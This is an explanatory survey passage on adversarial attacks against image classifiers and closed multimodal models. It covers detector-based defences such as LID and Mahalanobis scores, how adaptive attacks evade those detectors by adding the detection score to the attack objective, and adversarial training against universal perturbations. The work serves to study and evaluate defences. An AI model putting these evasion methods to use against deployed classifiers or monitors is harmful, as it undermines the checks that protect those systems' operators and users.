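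These rates depend heavily on what counts as similar enough. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of 90%, and its attack succeeded on only 3% to 15% of images, depending on the model. Many of the successes in the October experiment must have been looser matches, because the average similarity was only 54.2%. It would have been at least 60% if two-thirds of the answers had reached 90%.

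Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific error, are still harder to transfer than untargeted ones, which aim for any error. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested an existing method, M-Attack, on four open vision-language models. M-Attack succeeded in 14.1% of targeted attacks and 42.6% of untargeted ones.

A single perturbation can also push many images towards one target on closed models. Lu and colleagues report that, with a budget of 16/255, their universal perturbations are competitive with per-image attacks on the images used to make them. On new images, their success rate beat that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. The per-image perturbations tended to fail when added to other images, so perturbations don't have to be alike across images to transfer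 to a closed model.

### Searching in fewer directions

Some attackers can't see a network's weights but can submit images and read the scores. Estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time takes at least one query per value, or about 150,000 for a typical ImageNet network. If the attacker searches only k directions, k queries are enough.

An attacker restricted to the chosen directions needs a longer perturbation. If the boundary is flat and those directions capture a fraction α of the gradient's length, the perturbation must be 1/α times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. For k random directions out of d, α is about √(k/d), as before.

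| Directions searched | Fraction of gradient captured | Length compared with the shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,665 random | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 100 random | 0.026 | 39 |
| 100 shared, if they capture half | 0.5 | 2 |

An attacker can therefore save most of the queries without any shared structure. Dohmatob and colleagues cite the SimBA attack, which changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates and succeeds on more than 98.6% of images. Where the shortest perturbation has length 50, the calculation above gives about 475, still less than a quarter of the universal budget of 2,000.

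Shared directions would let the attacker use far fewer queries without needing such a long perturbation. But finding those directions takes gradients from the attacked network or a similar one. An attacker without access to the weights would have to get them from a similar network, so the reduction in queries also depends on transfer.

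## Can a defender detect adversarial examples by where they fall?

Detectors that flag inputs with unusual positions in a network's activation space can catch most adversarial examples from some attacks not designed to evade them. They usually fail when the attacker knows about them, because the attacker can search for an example that gets the target label and also lies in an ordinary region. Some defenders have therefore tried to train networks so that adversarial examples cluster in a recognisable region.

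### Four measures of an unusual position

Each of these detectors scores a new image based on where its representation lies among those of images the defender trusts, and rejects the image if the score crosses a threshold.

Kernel density puts a bell-shaped bump over each trusted representation and adds up their heights at the new image's representation. A low total means few trusted images are nearby. The best bump width varies a lot between datasets. Ma and colleagues chose 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN.

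A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new representation by its average distance to the k nearest trusted ones. It doesn't need to model the density of trusted representations as a sum of bumps, but it treats a given distance as equally suspicious in every direction.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by counting in standard deviations. If μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how representations spread around their class averages, the score is

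M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose the spread is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A representation 0.5 from the average scores 0.25 if it deviates in the first direction and 25 if it deviates in the second. This helps detect adversarial "dogs", which, as described earlier, can differ from real ones in directions that don't affect the label. They get a high score if real dogs hardly vary in those directions.

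Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times as many. If doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2^m, the local dimension is m. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

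LID(x) = −[ (1/k) × sum over i of log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.6, while four at 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 and 1 give 7.0. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so making every distance ten times larger doesn't change it.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ordinary point and an adversarial one that each have 50 neighbours nearby, an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92. The two points are identical on these density measures, but the ordinary point has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have higher LIDs because ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, while an attack can change every pixel value. An adversarial example's neighbours also tend to come from more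 than one class, which spreads them over more directions.

### How well did they seem to work?

To test this, Ma and colleagues computed each image's LID score at every layer of a network, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images. They then trained a logistic regression on the scores to separate adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones. The noise was as large as the adversarial perturbations, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting that an image had changed.

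The results below are AUC scores on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID | LID, trained only on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.9% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Small steps until the label changes | 68.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| 50 small steps | 98.7% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
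| Two pixels at a time | 85.8% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.4% | 98.9% | 93.3% |

The last column suggests that different attacks leave similar traces, since a detector trained only on the simplest attack also recognised the others. But different attacks can also push a detector's score in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues tested a detector based on uncertainty, measured by how much the network's answers vary when half of its activations are randomly switched off. After training on the one-step attack, this detector had an AUC of only 2.65% against the 50-step attack, meaning that nearly all of those adversarial images looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. This is probably because 50 steps move an image far past the boundary, where the network's answer is very stable.

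### How many alarms would be real?

A detector with impressive scores can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary inputs.

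The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one input in 100 is an attack, about 49% of the same detector's alarms are correct. False alarms also matter less if the system runs a second check that takes little compute than if it refuses the input.

The 5% of attacks that the detector misses can matter too, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

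### More confident attacks

Even an attack that was not designed to evade the detector can do so with different settings. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the Carlini–Wagner attack's margin κ, which sets how far the attack aims to raise the target class's score above every other score. At κ = 0, it is enough for the target class to have the highest score. At κ = 40, the attack aims for a lead of at least 40.

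They trained a new LID detector for each margin, using examples from the same attack with the same margin. This should have favoured the detector, but on CIFAR-10 it still did much worse against confident examples:

| Margin κ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.1% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial examples detected | 89.2% | 65.4% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 40.4% |

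The bottom row also shows how an AUC can mislead. The detector missed more than half of the attacks at the threshold used, even though its AUC of 83% looks respectable.

A single detector trained on all five margins did even worse at low margins, and it caught less than 45% of examples at every margin. Lu and colleagues also tried EAD, a variant of the attack that penalises the total size of the pixel changes as well as their L2 length. Even at κ = 0, the detector caught only 43% or 65% of these examples on CIFAR-10, depending on how EAD chose among the successful perturbations.

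The number of neighbours may help explain these results. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten from each class, so roughly half of an image's 20 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. LID is low for an image deep inside its class's group, because about ten of its neighbours are very close and the other ten are much further away. An image between two groups has a high LID because its 20 neighbours are all at similar distances. The detector might therefore be responding to examples near a boundary, and more confident attacks would escape it by moving examples further into a group. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 50-step attack also goes well past the boundary and the detector caught it easily.

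In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had an LID detector. The detector caught only 1% to 23% of the examples on CIFAR-10, but the danger was smaller than these rates suggest, because at κ = 0 the second network still classified 96% of the Carlini–Wagner examples correctly. The failures were more serious on MNIST, where about 68% of the EAD examples made with κ = 40 fooled the second network and escaped detection, compared with about 19% on CIFAR-10.

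### Attacking the classifier and detector together

An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the objective. If q(x + δ) is high for suspicious images, a targeted attack can minimise

L(x + δ, c) + β · q(x + δ)

where β sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. The gradient then points towards images that get the label c and also look ordinary to the detector.

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows how it was trained but can't see the trained detector, and one who knows everything about it. Six detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. Against attackers with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three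 gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of these defences adds an eleventh class to the usual ten and trains the network to put adversarial examples in it. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of examples made without knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network with the extra class in place and succeeded every time. The average L2 length of the perturbation rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

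Another defence keeps the detector separate from the classifier. It caught 98% of ordinary attacks. To attack both at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single classifier with an extra class, whose score is

(detector score + 1) × (highest class score)

The detector gives a positive score to images it classifies as adversarial. Suppose that "cat" scores 8, "dog" scores 5 and the detector's score is 0.5. The extra class scores 12 and wins, so the image counts as detected. If the attacker can change the scores to 6 for "cat", 9 for "dog" and −0.2 for the detector, the extra class scores only 7.2, so "dog" wins and the image fools both the classifier and the detector. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier. This attack also succeeded every time, and its perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.31.

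Neither defence worked well on CIFAR-10 even before the attacker adapted. Catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 5,700 would be real. Carlini and Wagner therefore warn against testing only on MNIST. They also recommend reporting false-alarm rates alongside detection rates, according to the summary in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

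Position-based detectors can be vulnerable to attacks that include the detector's measure in their objective. According to Ma and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner made attacks much harder for the kernel density detector to catch by adding the density to the objective. Ma and colleagues tried the same thing against LID, but their attack failed on at least 95.7% of images when the detector used one layer and on all of them when it used every layer. They concluded that adding LID to the objective didn't make detection any harder.

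But a failed attack is weak evidence that no attack can succeed. An image's nearest neighbours can change suddenly as the image moves, so the gradient of the LID score may be a poor guide for an attacker. Lu and colleagues note that other researchers had already evaded the same detector with high-confidence examples. Ma and colleagues describe LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

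Joe and colleagues later ran their own adaptive attacks, with 1,000 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03 got past both the LID and the Mahalanobis detectors essentially every time. However, the team tested only the LID score, not the full LID detector, which includes a logistic regression that Ma and colleagues had trained on top of the score.

### Why old clusters don't constrain a new attack

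An attacker needs only one image within the perturbation budget that gets the target label and avoids the detector. Thousands of earlier adversarial examples can cluster together without ruling out such an image, because the attacks that produced them weren't designed to find it.

A linear approximation gives an idea of how much it costs to avoid the cluster. Suppose that the target's score and the detector's score both change at a steady rate as the image moves, and the directions in which they rise fastest have a cosine of r. The attacker can keep the detector's score constant by using only the part of the target's direction that is perpendicular to the detector's. To raise the target's score by the same amount, the perturbation then has to be

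1 / √(1 − r²)

times as long.

| Cosine r | Extra length needed to avoid the detector |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.42 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 129% |

If this approximation holds, the 10% increase that Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST corresponds to a cosine of about 0.42. An attacker can do better than the table suggests if the detector's score can rise a little before it reaches the threshold.

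Evading the detector becomes very difficult only when r is close to 1, meaning that raising the target's score almost always makes the image look suspicious. But if the same were true for real images of the target class, the detector would reject those too. A useful detector therefore has to respond to a feature that attacks can't avoid but real images of the class don't have. Finding that adversarial examples from one attack cluster doesn't show that such a feature exists.

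The same applies to newer detectors that use something other than position. *A Few Large Shifts*, for example, found that attacks often cause sudden jumps between layers. An attacker has both the original and the altered image, so can measure these jumps and penalise them in the attack's objective. Experiments would be needed to measure how much this weakens the attack.

### What a reliable detector would imply

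Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images and labelling them correctly are closely related tasks, although detection seems easier. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

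The new classifier works as follows:

1. It gives the image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the label that comes with it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. It uses the label of the accepted image.

If the altered image is within ε/2 of its original, the search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image and therefore at most ε from the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of the original, so the answer is right.

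The classifier in the proof has to search the images near its input, and a 32×32 colour image can have about 10²⁹³¹ others within a distance of 4/255. Nobody could run the classifier if it had to try them all, and no efficient search method is known when the detector is a deep network.

Tramèr also proved a result in the other direction. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. This also needs an impractical search. The detector may reject some ordinary images, so its accuracy on them may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

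These results provide a way to check whether a detector's claims are believable. Tramèr took the claims for 14 detectors, calculated how accurate the slow classifier would be if those claims were true, and compared this with the best existing classifiers at half the perturbation size. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a more robust classifier than any that existed. The 14 include the position-based detectors and the one that uses an extra class.

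| Detector | Images | Perturbation size ε | Accuracy implied by its claims | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Extra class | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |

The implied accuracy is 100% minus the rates of ordinary classifier errors, false alarms and missed attacks. For one CIFAR-10 detector that had faced an adaptive attack, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which left 56%. The best classifier at half the perturbation size reached only 10%. The same detector was also reported to resist MNIST perturbations with an L2 length of 8.9, which is longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace most digits with real ones from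 another class.

This comparison doesn't prove that the detectors fail, because a classifier with unlimited time could in principle be much more robust than any practical one. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to explain the gap, since robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. Adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on all of their CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new ones, and the slow classifier doesn't use any extra training data.

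A simpler explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Some defences have been proved to work against every attack of a given size, and among these, detectors have about the same accuracy as classifiers facing attacks half as large. The best proven accuracy was 37% with a detector at an L∞ size of 8/255, and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

The proof works for any measure of distance, but it doesn't cover patch attacks if patch size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered. Two small patches in different corners can't always be replaced by one patch of their combined size, so this measure isn't a true distance.

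### Creating a separate cluster for attacks

Joe and colleagues found that adversarial representations overlapped with those of ordinary images. They concluded that no distance-based detector could work well on a network with this overlap, so they trained a new network to keep the two kinds of representation apart.

The new network has a fixed centre for each class, like the one in their MNIST experiment. It also has a centre at zero for adversarial examples. In each round of training, PGD pushes images towards the centres of wrong classes. Training then pulls successful adversarial examples towards the adversarial centre. It pulls failed ones back towards the centre of their original class, much as adversarial training does.

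The trained network still labels each image by the nearest class centre, but rejects the image if that centre is too far away. The threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary images are wrongly rejected. This decision doesn't use the adversarial centre, so the detector can catch attacks that don't land near it.

An adaptive attacker tries to move an image as close as possible to the centre of a wrong class. If the attack succeeds, the image gets the wrong label and also passes the detector. The table shows how often untargeted attacks of this kind succeeded on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained classifier in the last column acts as a detector by rejecting images when its confidence is low.

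| Budget | With adversarial centre | Without adversarial centre | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 82% |
| L2, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 74% |
| L1, 50 | 72% | 94% | 99% |
| L0, 20 | 53% | 60% | 64% |

The separate centre helped against all five attacks. At the L∞ budget of 0.03 used in training, the detector did no better than ordinary adversarial training, but it handled larger perturbations and other norms better. The strongest attack in the table still succeeded 72% of the time.

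However, the detector's average AUC at the L∞ budget of 0.06 was 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the adversarially trained classifier. A score below 0.5 means that adversarial images were typically closer to a class centre than ordinary ones were. The detector may therefore stop more attacks at one strict threshold and still be worse at ranking images by how suspicious they are.

A separate cluster can make a network easier to attack. On MNIST, the highest success rate in the main tests was 51%, but a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 2 succeeded 57% of the time, even when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms. The same attack succeeded 17% of the time without the adversarial centre, and 7% of the time against adversarial training.

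Joe and colleagues also checked that their detector wasn't just making gradients hard to use. Attacks that used the detector's gradients did better than those that didn't, and very large perturbations succeeded almost every time, as expected.

Their results are believable by Tramèr's standard. The network classified 84% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attack with a budget of 0.03 succeeded on 40% of those it could attack. That leaves an accuracy of about 50%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at roughly half the budget. The claim therefore neither requires nor amounts to a breakthrough. The defence's results come from its designers' own tests, and attackers with no stake in it might find stronger attacks.

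### Luring attacks to a known place

A defender can also build a shortcut to each wrong class into the network and detect attacks that use it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They train the network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a secret pattern, called a trapdoor. An attacker who follows the gradient towards that label tends to find the same shortcut, which produces a representation similar to the one the trapdoor causes. The detector rejects images whose representations are too similar to it.

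This defence creates a cluster for each target class, but an attacker can still search for adversarial examples outside those clusters. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the basic version to 0% without using larger perturbations. The AUC fell to 0.02, so his examples looked less like the trapdoor than ordinary images did. The break was partial because Shan and colleagues had by then changed the defence to counter his attack.

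Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, put the decoy class in the same place as the original by giving every class a duplicate. A CIFAR-10 network therefore has 20 classes instead of 10. Each training image appears twice, so a cat image is labelled "cat" once and "second cat" once. After training, a final layer adds the probabilities of each class and its duplicate.

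The idea is that an attack looking for the smallest change from "cat" to another label will find "second cat", which needs no change. The final layer then maps "second cat" back to "cat". Against a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0, the network classified 84.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 8.5% for an undefended one.

The decoy doesn't work against attacks that use their whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change. Lindqvist tried to counter these attacks by training the network on adversarial examples labelled with the duplicate classes, but PGD still reduced its accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 10.9% for the undefended network and 76.2% for an adversarially trained one. Lindqvist attributes this to the network's small size, but the adversarially trained network was the same size.

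Her adaptive test was also weaker than the ordinary attack. She removed the final layer, attacked the 20-class network and then put the layer back. The defended network classified 76.3% of the PGD examples made this way correctly, compared with 7.1% for plain PGD. With the layer removed, the attack can succeed by reaching a decoy class, which is what the defence is designed to make it do. An attacker who understood the defence would instead treat "cat" and "second cat" as one class and search for an image that the network assigns to neither.

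Some of the other attacks in these tests seem not to have worked properly. A targeted Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, and with κ = 40 the accuracy rose to 85.7%. Because these two attacks did so little harm to the undefended network, they can't show that the defence is strong. Carlini and Wagner's own targeted attacks succeeded every time, even on networks with a detector.

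## Does training against shared structure make a classifier robust?

Training a network on shared perturbations protects it well against new shared perturbations, often with little loss of accuracy. The protection mostly disappears when an attacker makes a separate perturbation for each image. One network trained this way classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a universal perturbation, but only 17% when PGD attacked each image individually.

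### Training on ten known perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the most direct defence in 2016. They made ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of 50%. For each image, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest length that fooled the network. A new universal perturbation made for the retrained network changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

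Ten directions may be too few. The diverse universal perturbations described earlier had cosines typical of random vectors in a 100-dimensional space. If the same is true of VGG-F, ten perturbations cover at most ten of those dimensions. Even if training made the network insensitive to all ten, a random vector in the shared space would keep √(90/100), or about 95%, of its length in the other 90 dimensions.

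But then each further round should have removed ten more dimensions, and the rate should have kept falling. The network's weights change every round, so new vulnerable directions can appear and old ones may return. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations. They also tested a defence by Perolat and colleagues that adds a new universal perturbation on each pass through the data and keeps all the earlier ones. It still gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training, so forgetting earlier perturbations is probably not the whole problem.

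### One perturbation that changes during training

Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights w that minimise

average over i of [ max over δᵢ of L(w, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

where each image xᵢ has its own worst perturbation δᵢ within the budget. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, move the maximum outside the average:

max over δ of [ average over i of L(w, xᵢ + δ) ]

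A single perturbation δ now has to raise the average loss across all the images. For each batch, the method adds the current δ to the images and updates the weights. It then moves δ one step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss and projects it back within the size limit. Because δ carries over from one batch to the next, training takes only about twice as long as normal training. A faster version updates the weights and δ from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no time to normal training.

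These are the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, one-step attack | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, sign updates | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The networks in the last two rows differ only in how the method updates δ. They look equally robust under a universal perturbation, but when Shafahi and colleagues attacked each image separately with 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 2.6% for the first network and 17.2% for the second.

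The method also works on ImageNet, where PGD training with such large budgets was not feasible at the time. With a budget of 10 levels out of 255, the method raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation from 3.9% to 42.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%, a much larger drop than on CIFAR-10. The version that needs less compute reached only 28.3% under a universal perturbation.

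### Sharing a perturbation within a group

A single δ that changes by one step per batch may lag behind the network, which is also changing. Mummadi and colleagues instead compute new perturbations for every batch. They split a batch of 128 images into groups of s and use PGD to find one perturbation per group. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. The network then learns to minimise

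σ · (loss under the group perturbations) + (1 − σ) · (loss on unaltered images)

where σ sets how much robustness matters compared with ordinary accuracy. While searching for a group's perturbation, they cap the loss for each image once the probability of its correct class falls to 20%. Without the cap, PGD could raise the group's average by making the network extremely confident about one wrong answer while leaving the other images correctly classified.

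If every attack finds the worst perturbation available to it, the losses come in a fixed order:

unaltered ≤ universal ≤ groups of 64 ≤ … ≤ groups of 2 ≤ per-image

Splitting a group of images that share a perturbation never lowers the loss, because the attacker can still use the same perturbation on both parts. A network with a low loss under per-image attacks therefore also has a low loss under universal ones, but the reverse need not be true. Larger groups bring the training loss closer to the universal loss, so the network loses less accuracy from training against perturbations that work on only one image.

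Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the L∞ size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made the network misclassify 75% of images. Sizes are in pixel levels out of 255, and higher numbers mean greater robustness. The table compares networks with similar accuracy.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
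| CIFAR-10 | Per-image | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Groups of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Per-image | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Groups of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Most of the improvement in robustness comes from adversarial training of any kind, and sharing perturbations across images adds a modest amount. On ImageNet, the advantage of sharing disappears at higher accuracy. Fooling the classifier took a perturbation of 20.2 levels after per-image training (74.8% accuracy) and 19.7 levels after training with perturbations shared across groups of 32 images (75.2% accuracy).

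An untargeted universal perturbation made the ordinary ImageNet network assign nearly every misclassified image to the same wrong class. After either kind of adversarial training, the wrong labels spread over many more classes. So the training seems to weaken the directions that push most images towards one label.

### One perturbation for each source class

A universal perturbation reduces accuracy more on some classes than on others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), adding one to CIFAR-10 images made a ResNet-18 less accurate on every class except "bird". We would expect this if the perturbation pushed images towards "bird", because a bird pushed that way keeps its correct label. Training on such a perturbation teaches the network little about attacks on birds.

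They therefore keep a separate perturbation ν_c for each true class c and train the network to minimise

average over classes c of [ max over ν_c of the average loss on images of class c ]

with all the perturbations limited to the same budget. This is the objective for classes of equal size. The table shows their results for wide residual networks at 8/255, with accuracy on unaltered images first and accuracy under a single universal perturbation second.

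| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% |
| Per-image, PGD | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% |
| One universal perturbation | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% |
| One perturbation per class | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the universal attack lowers the last network's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But Benz and colleagues report no results for per-image attacks. They also argue that nobody could use the class-wise perturbations as an attack, because the attacker would need to know each image's true class. But an attacker who chooses the image usually knows what it shows, so the class-wise perturbations would also have been a fair test.

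This method groups images by source class, Mummadi and colleagues form groups without regard to class, and Shafahi and colleagues use one group, so none of the three trains against structure specific to a target class. A defender could do that by keeping one perturbation targeted at each class and adding it to images of all the other classes.

### Why the protection doesn't extend to single images

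In the flat-boundary example from earlier, an image's shortest perturbation had a length of 50 and a cosine of only 0.025 with the universal perturbation. Suppose that training makes the network completely insensitive to the universal direction and changes nothing else. The universal perturbation now has no effect at any length. The shortest per-image perturbation grows to

50 / √(1 − 0.025²) ≈ 50.02

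which is an increase of 0.03%. Real training changes more than one direction, but a defence can clearly eliminate a universal perturbation without getting in the way of a per-image attack.

Mummadi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The targeted attacks were designed to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene, whatever the photograph showed. The table gives the L∞ size, in levels, at which an attack succeeded.

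| Training | Per-image, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Per-image | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Groups of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

The two defended networks classified unaltered photographs about equally well. Compared with training on single-image perturbations, training on perturbations shared by groups of images nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation needed to fool the network, but roughly halved the size of the per-image one. The comparison is imperfect because the perturbation budget in training was 30 levels for groups and 8 for single images.

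Their explanation is that a per-image perturbation can both add patterns from the target scene and erase what is already in the photograph, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase edges, because they are in a different place in every photograph, so it has to work by adding patterns. Training on shared perturbations therefore teaches the network to resist added patterns but not erasure. The universal perturbation that succeeded against the group-trained network visibly contained the target scene and dominated the photograph.

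Ordinary adversarial training makes a new perturbation for each image, so it doesn't depend on any structure that images share. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues attacked kept 61.6% accuracy at 8/255. This is much higher than the 17.2% from universal training, though the networks and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Deleting directions from the image

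A defender could remove the vulnerable directions from every image before classifying it, instead of retraining the network. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the defence replaces x with x − VVᵀx. An attacker who knows this can still perturb the image in the remaining directions. If the removed directions capture a fraction α of the gradient's length and the correct class keeps the same lead, the shortest perturbation becomes 1/√(1 − α²) times as long, the same factor as when an attacker avoids a detector. Removing half of the gradient's length makes the perturbation only 15% longer, and doubling the perturbation's length requires removing 87%.

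Removing that much of the gradient would probably ruin the network's accuracy. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for the directions along which the decision boundary around each class curves most, averaged over many images. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a faint pattern of diamond stripes made the network classify images of all kinds as "frog". Other directions made it classify frogs as something else. They then kept only the parts of the test images that lay along a small number of these directions per class. In many cases the network still classified the images nearly as well as before, while the directions with little curvature contributed almost nothing. Ordinary attacks also lay largely within the directions the network used for classification.

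Shrinking an image and enlarging it again is a simple way to delete directions, because it removes fine detail. Jetley and colleagues tried this with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the smallest perturbations that fooled the undefended network, then scaled them by various factors.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on unaltered images | Labels changed, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
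|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

The defence looks effective in the second column of results only because the perturbations were just long enough to succeed without it. Even at ten times that length, they were only about 2% as long as the images. The perturbations were also computed without taking the shrinking into account. When Jetley and colleagues restricted the attack to the directions that survive the shrinking, it was as effective as before.

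Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy. Universal adversarial training seems to contradict this, since the class-wise version made a CIFAR-10 network almost immune to universal perturbations while lowering accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The results probably differ because Jetley and colleagues deleted directions from networks that had already learned to depend on them. A network that trains without those directions can learn to use other features, though these may be just as easy for per-image attacks to exploit. Mummadi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on defended networks.

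### Keeping a few directions in a text classifier

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that a projection can improve the robustness of BERT, a language model, with almost no loss of accuracy. They applied the projection to BERT's final representation of a text. They found that the representations of ordinary texts lie mostly in a few dimensions, and the changes caused by attacks mostly in a few others.

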